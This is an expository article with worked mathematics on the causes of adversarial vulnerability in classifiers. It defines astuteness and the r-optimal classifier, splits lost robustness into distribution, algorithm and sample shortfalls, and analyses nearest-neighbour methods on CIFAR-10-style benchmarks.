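# Why Adversarial Examples Arise: The Data Distribution, Too Few Samples, or the Learning Algorithm

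## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "aeroplane" for photographs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is often too small for a person to see, and the classifier may be very accurate on unaltered inputs. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, and simpler classifiers such as linear rules and nearest neighbours have it too. Researchers have since developed many attacks and defences, but there is little agreement on why the weakness exists. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call its origins "mysterious".

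Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The most common rule for attacks on CIFAR-10 allows each number to change by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range. For comparison, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, includes an ordinary network, which labels 94.78% of the test images correctly without an attack and 0.0% under attack within the 8/255 limit.

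### Distribution, sample, algorithm and classifier

A score like that one depends on four things. The data distribution *D* gives the probability of each pairing of an input *x* with a label *y*. Nobody can write down *D* for photographs. The training sample *Sₙ* is a list of *n* examples drawn from *D*, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The learning algorithm *A* is the procedure that turns a sample into a classifier. For a neural network, it includes the architecture, the quantity that training minimises and the method of minimising it. The fourth is the trained classifier that *A* produces from *Sₙ*. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) writes it as *A*(*Sₙ*, ·), where the dot stands for a new input.

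The attacker has full knowledge of the sample, the algorithm and the trained classifier, but can alter only the inputs that arrive after training. Robustness is therefore defined for a classifier and a distribution, without reference to the sample or the algorithm. Both still affect it, since classifiers can differ greatly in robustness when different algorithms train on the same sample, or when the same algorithm trains on a small sample and a large one. The claim that "neural networks are not robust" does not separate the roles of the distribution, the sample and the algorithm.

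### From distance to astuteness

To call a change small, one needs a distance. Two are in common use:

$$\|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|x-x'\|_\infty=\max_i |x_i-x'_i|.$$

The Euclidean distance combines the changes to all the coordinates, while the maximum change depends only on the coordinate that moved most. A perturbation of size *r* is a change whose length, in the chosen distance, is at most *r*. The inputs within distance *r* of *x* form a ball *B*(*x*, *r*), which is round for the Euclidean distance and a cube for the maximum change. In high dimension, the same radius can allow very different changes under the two distances. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a maximum change of 0.031 but a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Euclidean limits for the same images are usually far lower. RobustBench uses 0.5, and *Intriguing Properties of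 Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses 36/255, or about 0.14.

The robustness radius of a classifier *f* at an input *x* is the distance from *x* to the nearest input with a different label:

$$\rho(f,x)=\inf\{\,d(x,x') : f(x')\neq f(x)\,\}.$$

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, give a one-dimensional example. Half of the data is labeled + and spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, and the other half is labeled − and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A classifier that answers + below 0.25 and − from there on makes no mistakes, but its robustness radius at the input 0.2 is only 0.05, because moving the input that far to the right changes the answer to −. If perturbations can be as large as 0.1, they can change the answer for every + input between 0.15 and 0.25, which is two fifths of that class and one fifth of all the data. Moving the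 threshold to 0.375, the middle of the gap between the classes, keeps accuracy perfect and leaves every data point at least 0.125 from the threshold, so perturbations of size 0.1 can no longer change any of the answers.

One might ask for a large robustness radius at every possible input. Only a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, can meet that demand. Any other classifier has a boundary somewhere, and inputs right beside the boundary have a radius close to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore look only at the inputs that the distribution produces. With μ for the distribution of inputs without their labels, they define robustness at radius *r* as

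$$R(f,r,\mu)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\rho(f,x)\ge r\big].$$

This is a reasonable measure but a poor goal, since the true label *y* appears nowhere in it. The constant classifier has a robustness of 1 at every radius and is useless. What one wants is a classifier that is right and stays right, and for that Wang and colleagues use astuteness. In the form that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give it,

$$\mathrm{Ast}_D(f,r)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x'\in B(x,r)\big].$$

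Wang and colleagues' definition requires *f*(*x*) = *y* and ρ(*f*, *x*) ≥ *r*. The two definitions can differ only for inputs exactly *r* from a change of label. On the line, at radius 0.1, the classifier that switches at 0.25 has an astuteness of 0.8, the one that switches at 0.375 has 1, and a constant classifier has 0.5. With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, a constant classifier would have 0.1. At radius zero, astuteness equals accuracy, and it cannot rise as the radius grows. Papers on neural networks mostly call the same quantity robust accuracy, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) note in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

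Even the most accurate classifier possible can have zero astuteness. An input *x* has the label + with probability η(*x*), and the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts + wherever η(*x*) is at least 1/2 and − elsewhere. Because it always predicts the likelier label, no classifier can have higher accuracy on that distribution. In an example constructed by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and η varies between 0 and 1 as a sine wave with period *r*/2. For *r* = 0.1, the wave completes twenty cycles, so the Bayes-optimal classifier changes its prediction every 0.025. It is right about 82% of the time, but its astuteness at radius 0.1 is zero because it makes both predictions within 0.1 of every input. A constant classifier is right half the time, and its prediction never changes, so its astuteness is 0.5. A classifier with the highest astuteness that a distribution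 allows at radius *r* is called *r*-optimal, and it may be very different from the Bayes-optimal classifier.

This conflict cannot arise when the classes are far enough apart. Data are *r*-separated if inputs of different classes always lie more than 2*r* apart. Balls of radius *r* around two such inputs never overlap, so no perturbed input needs two labels. Giving each input the label of the nearest class then achieves an astuteness of 1. If *x* belongs to class *a* and *x′* is within *r* of *x*, every member of another class is more than 2*r* from *x* and hence more than *r* from *x′*, so class *a* is still the nearest. Yang and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. In the example on the line, the gap is 0.25, so the data are 0.1-separated but not 0.15-separated. Separation makes an astute classifier possible but does not ensure that a given classifier is astute, as the one with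 its switch at 0.25 shows. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, call a set *r*-separated when inputs with opposite labels lie more than *r* apart, which is half the distance required here.

### Adversarial training

The usual way to make a neural network more astute is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as one optimisation inside another:

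$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, δ for the perturbation, and *L* for the loss, which grows as the network's output moves away from the right label. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. It starts from a random point within the limit, takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs instead of the originals. On CIFAR-10, with seven attack steps per training image, Mądry and colleagues obtained a network with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under their strongest attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Some drop in accuracy on unaltered images is normal. *VanillaBench*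 (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at 8/255 and found average accuracies of 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under attack. Their accuracy on unaltered images was on average 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

### Tested and certified figures

Astuteness is easy to define and very hard to measure. On a set of *m* test images one would like to compute

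$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i \text{ for every } x'\in B(x_i,r)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The trouble is the phrase "for every". The ball around one image contains far too many inputs to try, and the exact calculation for a neural network is NP-hard: in the worst case, the running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. In practice researchers approach the number from above or from below.

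A successful attack on an image proves that the classifier is not astute there. A failed one proves nothing, since a better attack might have succeeded. The share of images that survive is therefore an upper bound on the share where the classifier is astute, and further attacks can only lower it. The leaderboard described in *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) invite outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular defence. These have sometimes lowered the figure considerably, in one case from 71.28% to 64.20% and in another from 18.50% to 7.40%. The ordinary network's 0.0% also comes from attacks, but a stronger attack could not lower it.

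A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness by proving that no perturbation of size *r* can change the label. One method limits how fast the network's scores can change. A network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose the whole list of scores never moves by more than *L* times the Euclidean distance that the input moves, a property called being *L*-Lipschitz. A perturbation of size *r* then shrinks the right label's lead over any rival by at most √2·*L*·*r*. (The √2 enters because one score may fall while the other rises.) Dividing the lead over the closest rival by √2·*L* therefore gives a distance within which the label cannot change, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes geometrically as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Overestimating *L* makes this distance too small. For a standard network, the simple estimate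 of *L*, which multiplies the constants of the separate layers, is usually far too large. Prach and Lampert avoid this by building networks in which every layer has a constant of 1. Other certificates use interval arithmetic, which follows the whole permitted range of inputs through the network layer by layer and checks that the right label still has the highest score at the end.

The two approaches can leave a wide gap. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) shows this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, comparing adversarial training with certified training, which builds the guaranteed bounds into the quantity that training minimises.

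| Network | Unaltered images | Tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entry on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | none given |
| Adversarial training (De Palma) | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Certified training, mean of six runs (De Palma) | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| Certified training, five-layer network on RobustBench | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The 0.0% in the second row means that no image was proved safe, not that attacks succeeded. De Palma ran a verifier on the first 500 test images, and attacks failed on more than 40% of the full test set, so the true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two. Certified training narrows this gap to about a percentage point but greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Both kinds of figure describe a particular set of test images, while astuteness refers to the distribution they were drawn from. With 10,000 images the sampling error is about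 half a percentage point, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Even the highest-scoring classifier in the table fails on at least a quarter of the test images, mislabeling them either as they are or after a change of at most 8/255 per value. Wang and colleagues allow for three causes of low astuteness: the distribution, the sample and the algorithm. A finished classifier's score is compatible with any of them.

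## Three causes of vulnerability and how to add them up

### The definitions of 2018

The distribution, the sample and the algorithm act together, so separating them means changing one while holding the others still. Wang and colleagues start with the sample. An algorithm *A* trains on more and more examples from the same distribution *D*, and each training run yields a classifier with some robustness *R* at radius *r*. Averaging over all the samples that *D* might have produced removes the luck of the draw. The distributional robustness of *A* on *D* is the value that this average approaches:

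$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\mathbb{E}_{S_n\sim D}\big[R(A(S_n,\cdot),r,\mu)\big].$$

If robustness is still missing in this limit, no amount of further data will supply it.

Finite-sample robustness concerns the same quantity, *R*(*A*(*Sₙ*, ·), *r*, μ), at a finite *n*. Wang and colleagues usually describe it with bounds that hold with high probability over the draw of the training set. They give no formula for algorithmic robustness, observing only that robustness also depends on the training algorithm and that some variants of nearest neighbours may be more robust than the standard version. Nearest neighbours is a method that labels an input by the training examples closest to it. In the slides for a 2017 talk, they match each kind of robustness with a cause of vulnerability: "data distribution", "too few samples" and "bad algorithm".

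They took the scheme from the theory of bias and variance. Suppose an algorithm estimates a number *h* from noisy data, and its estimate ĥ varies with the training sample. The average squared error then splits exactly in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat h-h)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}\hat h-h\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat h-\mathbb{E}\hat h)^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error of the average estimate. The other is the variance, the scatter of the estimates from sample to sample. Wang and colleagues liken distributional robustness to bias and finite-sample robustness to variance. The likeness is loose. Bias and variance both refer to a single *n*, whereas distributional robustness refers to an infinite one. A variance also cannot be negative, while robustness at a finite *n* may lie on either side of its limit. (Variance in the strict sense is something researchers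 have measured in trained networks, and it is a separate kind of evidence.)

Because a constant classifier has perfect robustness, the averages and limits from here on are those of astuteness and not of *R*.

Two of the three names already had other meanings. Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of training that picks the parameters *w* with the lowest expected loss on the worst distribution in some set *Q*:

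$$\min_w\,\max_{P\in Q}\,C_P(w).$$

*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives an example with a majority and a minority group. Ordinary training classifies 97% of the majority correctly but only 58% of the minority. With distributionally robust optimisation, the figures are 83% and 82%. Distributional robustness in the 2018 sense is unrelated, because it involves one distribution and a growing sample, with no worst case over distributions. The two are easy to confuse because one can also write adversarial training as distributionally robust optimisation. Słowik and Bottou explain that *Q* then contains every distribution that results from moving each input by a permitted amount.

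"Algorithmic robustness" also has an older meaning. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) call an algorithm robust if all possible examples can be divided into *K* parts so that a test example has nearly the same loss as any training example in its part. This property limits the gap between training error and test error, but it does not protect against attacks. For example, the Bayes-optimal classifier for Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's sine wave changes its prediction every 0.025 between 0 and 1. Dividing the examples by the 40 intervals and two labels gives 80 parts, and the error is constant within each part. An algorithm that always returned this classifier would be perfectly robust in Xu and Mannor's sense, but its astuteness at radius 0.1 would be zero.

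### Why a bad limit need not be the fault of the data

Placing distributional robustness under the heading "data distribution" suggests that a low limit is the fault of the data. It need not be, because the limit belongs to an algorithm and a distribution together. The slides of Wang and colleagues contain an example themselves. In a region where 70% of the labels are + and 30% are −, nearest neighbours has a limiting robustness of 0. A variant that first deletes training points until opposite labels lie far apart has a limiting robustness of 1 on the same data. (Its astuteness there cannot exceed 0.7, since 30% of the labels go against any fixed answer.)

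The limit can also be low when the labels have no noise. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri examine the histogram rule, which cuts the input space into ever smaller cells as the sample grows and takes a majority vote in each. They apply it to the data on the line with + below 0.25 and − above 0.5. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains a training example, so the rule gives it the default label −. The learned classifier switches at 0.25 however large the sample, and its astuteness at radius 0.1 stays at 0.8, although 1 is possible. In an experiment on two interlocking crescents of points, 0.1-separated and free of noise, the histogram rule's astuteness approached 0.5 as the training set grew, while that of nearest neighbours approached 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri attribute the histogram rule's result to its shrinking cells, which leave more and more points close to an empty cell with the default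 label.

A high limit is more informative than a low one. If an algorithm approaches an astuteness of 0.9 on a distribution, then classifiers with astuteness close to 0.9 exist, so the distribution cannot explain another classifier's much lower score. A low limit leaves open whether a better classifier exists.

### The r-optimal classifier

To assess the data alone, one needs a quantity with no algorithm in it. The natural choice is the astuteness of the *r*-optimal classifier:

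$$A^*=\max_f\,\mathrm{Ast}_D(f,r).$$

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, introduced this classifier and showed how to construct it. For any classifier *f*, let *Sⱼ* be the set of inputs that *f* labels *j* and that have a robustness radius of at least *r*. Only these inputs count towards astuteness, and each counts by the probability that its true label is *j*:

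$$\mathrm{Ast}_D(f,r)=\sum_j\int_{S_j}\Pr(y=j\mid x)\,d\mu(x).$$

The sets for different labels must be at least 2*r* apart. If two points from different sets were closer than that, their midpoint would be less than *r* from both and would need both labels. Conversely, given any sets that far apart, we can build a classifier by assigning label *j* to everything within *r* of *Sⱼ*. Finding *A*\* therefore means choosing sets at least 2*r* apart that contain as much correctly labelled probability as possible. When *r* = 0, the separation requirement disappears, so each input gets its most likely label and *A*\* is the Bayes-optimal classifier.

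The same reasoning gives *A*\* for the sine wave. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri print the probability of + as ½ + sin(4π*x*/*r*), which would range from −½ to 1½. The formula needs a factor of ½ before the sine:

$$\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sin\frac{4\pi x}{r}.$$

At *r* = 0.1, a constant classifier has astuteness 0.5, while the Bayes-optimal classifier has 0. By the argument about regions, 0.5 is also the maximum, so *A*\* = 0.5. A classifier that is astute for some inputs of each label must leave a gap of at least 0.2 between the two regions. This gap spans four full waves and removes 0.1 from the constant classifier's 0.5. Placing the edges of the two regions where the wave is favourable recovers at most 0.016, and any further gap also loses more than it recovers.

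"Always +" and "always −" tie for the highest astuteness on the sine wave. Such ties have been studied in the literature, where an *r*-optimal classifier is called an adversarial Bayes classifier. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which tied classifiers differ in ordinary accuracy. To allow for ties, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define success by the value *A*\* rather than by closeness to a particular classifier. An algorithm is *r*-consistent if, on every distribution and for large enough *n*, its astuteness is with high probability at least *A*\* − ε. They measure this astuteness at a radius slightly below *r* because, when two classes are exactly 2*r* apart, no finite sample can locate the boundary exactly.

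*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) uses a different benchmark from *A*\*. It maximizes robustness while keeping accuracy at the Bayes-optimal level. On the sine wave, a classifier that meets this benchmark keeps all the rapid switches, so its astuteness at radius 0.1 is 0. Someone who will not give up any ordinary accuracy may prefer this benchmark. *A*\* instead measures the highest astuteness achievable against an attacker with a budget of *r*.

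### The three shortfalls

Write *Aₙ* for the expected astuteness of a given algorithm trained on *n* examples, and *L* for the limit of *Aₙ* as *n* grows. The astuteness missing from a perfect score is then

$$1-A_n=\underbrace{(1-A^*)}_{\text{distribution}}+\underbrace{(A^*-L)}_{\text{algorithm}}+\underbrace{(L-A_n)}_{\text{sample}}.$$

This is a rearrangement, not a published theorem. It adds and subtracts *A*\* and *L*, so it holds whenever the limit *L* exists. Its usefulness depends on how much we can learn about *A*\* and *L*.

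The distribution shortfall, 1 − *A*\*, depends only on *D* and *r*, so no learner can reduce it with any amount of data. It includes the errors that the Bayes-optimal classifier makes without an attacker, so it measures more than vulnerability. *A*\* is also a maximum over all classifiers, including ones that no feasible computation could find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly lists computational hardness as a separate difficulty, alongside fragile geometry and inefficient use of samples.

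The algorithm shortfall, *A*\* − *L*, is the gap in astuteness that remains between this algorithm and the best classifier even with unlimited data. It is never negative, because no classifier exceeds *A*\*. The sample shortfall, *L* − *Aₙ*, is the gap between the algorithm's astuteness at the current sample size and its limit with unlimited data, and it can be positive or negative. These shortfalls do not match the 2018 terms one to one. Low distributional robustness, restated for astuteness, means a low *L*, so it reflects the distribution and algorithm shortfalls together, which sum to 1 − *L*. Changing the algorithm can alter both *L* and *Aₙ*, so algorithmic robustness affects both the algorithm and sample shortfalls.

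Learning theory has similar decompositions. The closest is in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023), which splits the adversarial excess risk into an approximation error and a generalisation error. This excess risk is the amount by which a trained model's error under attack exceeds the lowest achievable. When the loss counts errors, it equals *A*\* − *Aₙ*, the sum of the algorithm and sample shortfalls. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses three parts for ordinary learning. Approximation error comes from the limits of what the chosen networks can represent, statistical error from judging them on a finite sample, and optimisation error from training that fails to find the network with the lowest training loss. Any of the three can contribute to the algorithm shortfall if it persists as *n* grows.

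Even a flawless optimiser can leave an algorithm shortfall, because training seldom minimises the number of errors directly. It minimises a smoother substitute, often a convex (upward-curving) function of the classifier's score. In the limit, minimising the usual substitutes also minimises ordinary errors, but it need not minimise errors under attack. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves that, under reasonable assumptions about the distribution, minimising a convex substitute is guaranteed to minimise errors under attack exactly when the *r*-optimal classifier is unique in a certain technical sense. Otherwise, the classifier that minimises the substitute can fall short of *A*\* even when the whole distribution is known.

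### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 when the input is above ½, and with probability 0.1 when it is below ½. The attacker can move an input by up to *r* = 0.05.

The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts 1 above ½ and 0 below, and is right 90% of the time. The attacker can push inputs within 0.05 of ½ across that threshold. The classifier is right on 90% of the other inputs, which make up 0.9 of the total, so its astuteness is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. No classifier does better. If a classifier is astute on some inputs of each label, the regions for the two labels are at least 0.1 apart, so they cover at most 0.9 of the inputs. At any input it is right with probability at most 0.9, so its astuteness is at most 0.81. If it is astute for only one label, its astuteness is at most 0.5, since each label makes up half the data.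 Therefore *A*\* = 0.81 and the distribution shortfall is 0.19. Label noise accounts for 0.10 of this even without an attacker, and the attacker adds the other 0.09.

Different classifiers can also tie in astuteness on this distribution. A switch anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55 gives an astuteness of 0.81, but ordinary accuracy drops from 0.90 in the middle of that range to 0.86 at either end.

Now suppose the algorithm is one-nearest-neighbour, which copies the label of the closest training point. With plentiful data that point lies very near the input, and its label is in effect a second draw from the same probabilities. It matches the true label with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is the limiting accuracy. A theorem of Wang and colleagues on noisy labels implies that the limiting astuteness is 0, and in this example a short calculation also shows why. The classifier is astute at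 an example with label *y* only if every training point within 0.05 of it has the label *y*. Each training point has a chance of at least 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of landing in that range with the other label, so the chance that none of 1,000 points does so is at most 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

So *L* = 0, and the algorithm shortfall equals *A*\*. But training on a single point produces a constant classifier. It classifies half the examples correctly, and no perturbation can change its output, so *A*₁ = 0.5.

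| Training points | Expected astuteness | Distribution shortfall | Algorithm shortfall | Sample shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | about 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.81 | about −0.60 |
| 1,000 | below 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.81 | between −0.01 and 0 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |

Two points do better than one on average, because when their labels differ, the classifier often has a single switch not far from the middle. In the long run, though, the classifier loses its initial astuteness as data is added. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, call this pattern dipping: performance may improve at first, then deteriorates and never recovers, so the best sample size is finite. In the cases they survey, the learner optimises something other than the measure used to judge it, and its class of classifiers does not contain the best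 one. Ordinary training meets the first condition when the measure is astuteness. They distinguish dipping from peaking, a temporary deterioration around the sample size that matches the learner's capacity. A fall in robustness between two sample sizes could be either, so it is weak evidence about the limit.

The table puts 0.81 under "algorithm", and changing the algorithm would remove this loss. A learner that predicts 1 above a single threshold and 0 below it, with the threshold chosen to minimise training errors, approaches an astuteness of 0.81 on the same data. Cleaning the labels would also remove the loss. Without noise, *A*\* would be 0.9 and nearest neighbours would reach it, so the algorithm shortfall would be zero. The loss comes from noisy labels combined with an algorithm that reproduces them, but the formula has no separate term for combinations. It counts only the loss that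 no algorithm could avoid under the distribution, and any other loss that remains with unlimited data under the algorithm.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, generalise the example to every classifier that fits its noisy training labels exactly. They count the inputs near which the classifier somewhere contradicts the noise-free label, and prove that with probability 1 − δ the share of such inputs is at least a quarter once

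$$n\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{q}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

Here *q* is the share of wrong labels and *N* is the number of balls of radius *r*/2 needed to cover the inputs. In the worked example *N* is 20 and *q* is 0.1, so about 10,700 examples suffice for a probability of 95%. In high dimension *N* becomes enormous. For MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples at *r* = 0.2. Yet label noise already harms the robustness of networks trained on 50,000 of these images. The bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions, because training points on a high-dimensional sphere lie so far apart that some classifier can fit an exponentially large noisy sample and stay robust almost everywhere. Paleka and Sanyal infer that the harm in practice depends on which classifier the algorithm tends to find among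 the many that fit the data.

### Two meanings of "too few samples"

The sample shortfall describes the learning curve of one algorithm. Someone who blames a failure on too few samples may mean something stronger, that no algorithm could have learned a robust classifier from so little data. For a single known distribution this stronger claim is never true, since a "learner" could return the *r*-optimal classifier without looking at any data. It becomes meaningful for a family of distributions that the learner must tell apart. The number of examples that the best possible learner needs is then

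$$n^*(\varepsilon)=\min\{\,n:\text{some algorithm has } A_n\ge A^*-\varepsilon \text{ on every } D \text{ in the family}\,\}.$$

The two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions. In the worked example with one training point, nearest neighbours has a negative sample shortfall, so on its own learning curve its astuteness is already higher than it would be with unlimited data. But if the switch could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no learner could locate it from one example, so the sample is far too small in the stronger sense. The reverse also happens, because a poor algorithm may need a million examples where a better one needs a thousand. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) is about how many samples well-designed learners need, and notes that adversarial training alone may not guarantee robust learning.

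Experiments often measure something between the performance of one fixed algorithm and that of the best possible learner. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) trained networks on subsets of several sizes and, for each subset size *n*, reported the best result across all the model sizes and training perturbations tried. The resulting curve doesn't describe a single fixed algorithm, because the best settings can change with *n*. It also doesn't show what the best possible learner would do, because every candidate was a network trained in much the same way.

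The 2018 experiments found that reaching any given test accuracy took many more examples under attack than without one. Part of that difference could come from the distribution, because if *A*\* is lower than the best ordinary accuracy, the same percentage is a more demanding target under attack. A fairer comparison measures each task against its own optimum. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) does this in a mathematically tractable setting, where the learner receives a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, along with the input it must classify. The adversarially trained learner approaches the lowest possible error under attack, so the algorithm shortfall vanishes in this setting. To come within a fixed distance of the respective optimum, ordinary prediction needs one demonstration, while robust prediction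 needs a number that grows like √*d*, where *d* is the dimension of the input. The extra need for data in this setting is therefore not a by-product of a harder target.

### The limit when the model grows

The remaining difficulty is that *L* depends on what the algorithm would do at sample sizes that nobody has tried. Suppose someone trains on 1,000 points from the worked example and takes a majority vote among the 101 nearest neighbours. If the rule is "always use 101 neighbours", then *L* = 0 and the algorithm shortfall is 0.81. If the rule is "use more neighbours as the sample grows" and the number grows fast enough, the classifier approaches the Bayes-optimal one, which in this example is also *r*-optimal, so *L* = 0.81 and the algorithm shortfall is zero. Both rules give the same classifier at 1,000 points, with the same astuteness, so whether its failures are attributed to the algorithm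 or to the sample depends entirely on which rule one assumes for larger samples.

A neural network's algorithm shortfall is well defined only once someone has specified how its width, depth and training time change as *n* goes to infinity, and there is no agreed way to do this. If the architecture stays fixed, whatever a network of that size cannot represent is still missing in the limit and counts towards the algorithm shortfall. If the network grows with the data, as practitioners usually let it, the approximation error may shrink towards zero, and the same missing astuteness at 50,000 images then counts towards the sample shortfall. Growth can also lower the limit. A network that is always large enough to fit every wrong label may behave like one-nearest-neighbour, which has a low limit, whereas a network of fixed size would eventually have to average out the label noise.

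## Nearest neighbours and other local methods, worked through

A few simple classifiers avoid this ambiguity because their definitions determine how they behave as the sample grows. Mathematicians have proved what astuteness some of them reach in the limit. The best studied is the *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new input by majority vote among the *k* training inputs closest to it. Kernel classifiers combine the labels of all training examples but give distant ones little weight, and histogram rules take a separate majority vote in each cell of a grid. These are called local methods because the label they give an input depends mainly on the training examples near it.

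### A fixed number of neighbours

Wang and colleagues prove that if *k* stays fixed as the sample grows, the robustness radius shrinks to zero at any input *x* whose label is uncertain, meaning η(*x*) is neither 0 nor 1. They assume that the inputs have a probability density near *x* and that η is continuous there.

The proof starts from an arbitrarily small distance ε. Inside the ball of radius ε around *x*, place *m* much smaller balls that do not overlap, each with a positive probability of receiving training points. Once the sample is large enough, every small ball very probably contains at least *k* of them. The *k* nearest neighbours of each ball's centre then lie inside that ball, so no two centres share a neighbour. Given the positions of the training points, their labels are independent, and the votes at the *m* centres are therefore *m* independent trials. If the minority label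 has a probability of at least *q* throughout the region, all *k* neighbours of a given centre carry it with probability at least *qᵏ*. The chance that this happens at none of the centres is at most

$$\big(1-q^k\big)^m.$$

For fixed *k* this goes to zero as *m* grows, and we can make *m* as large as we like by shrinking the balls. By the same argument, some other centre has *k* neighbours that all carry the majority label. The classifier therefore gives both labels within ε of *x*, so whichever label it gives at *x*, an attacker can reach the other.

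With *k* = 3 and a minority probability of 0.1, a given centre has three minority neighbours with probability 0.001. Among 5,000 balls, the chance that none is all-minority is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The proof uses more balls than it needs here, because two minority neighbours out of three already decide the vote. A centre has at least two with probability 0.028, so fewer than 180 balls are enough to make the chance of finding no such centre equally small.

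Ordinary accuracy can stay high even when the classifier is not robust. In the worked example with 10% wrong labels, moving from one neighbour to three raises the limiting accuracy from 0.82 to 0.88, close to the best possible 0.90, but the limiting astuteness is zero in both cases. The theorem applies only in the limit, as the training set grows without bound. 180 balls with three training points each already require 540 training points within ε of *x*, and a realistic sample in many dimensions may have none that close. With such a sample, the classifier can be more robust than it would be with unlimited data.

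A fixed *k* is enough where the labels are certain. Suppose every point within *r* of *x* is surrounded by inputs that always have the same label as *x*. Once each of those points has *k* training points close to it, every vote is unanimous and correct. Wang and colleagues also give a sample size that guarantees this with a given probability, but the bound is very loose. In two dimensions, with *k* = 1 and "close" meaning the nearest 1% of the distribution, the formula gives more than a billion examples for a probability of 90%.

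### How many neighbours are enough

For ordinary accuracy, *k* only has to grow without limit while *k*/*n*, the fraction of training points that vote, goes to zero. A larger *k* makes the vote at a given input less likely to be wrong, and a shrinking fraction keeps the neighbours close to the input. Against an attacker, the vote must be correct at every point in the ball around the input. Wang and colleagues therefore use uniform convergence, which guarantees that the average label is close to its expected value in all balls simultaneously. There are infinitely many balls, but in *d* dimensions they can pick out only about *n*ᵈ⁺¹ different subsets of *n* training points, so it is enough to control that many averages.

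Their theorem requires *k* to be at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n}.$$

The classifier is then very likely to be robust at radius *r* wherever η stays clearly on one side of ½ throughout the ball. Its astuteness approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is not always the highest possible. But for MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, the formula gives about 22,700 neighbours, ignoring constants. Only about 6,000 training images show each digit, so most of an image's neighbours would show a different digit.

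The required *k* is this large partly because the proof uses the same error bound for every ball. That bound is the one for the largest balls, about √(*d* log *n*/*n*) as a share of the whole sample. A ball with *k* points holds a share of *k*/*n*, so the error is relatively small only if *k* is well above √(*dn* log *n*). Small balls have smaller errors, and an inequality in the appendix of Wang and colleagues accounts for this. Using it in full lowers the requirement to a multiple of *d* log *n*.

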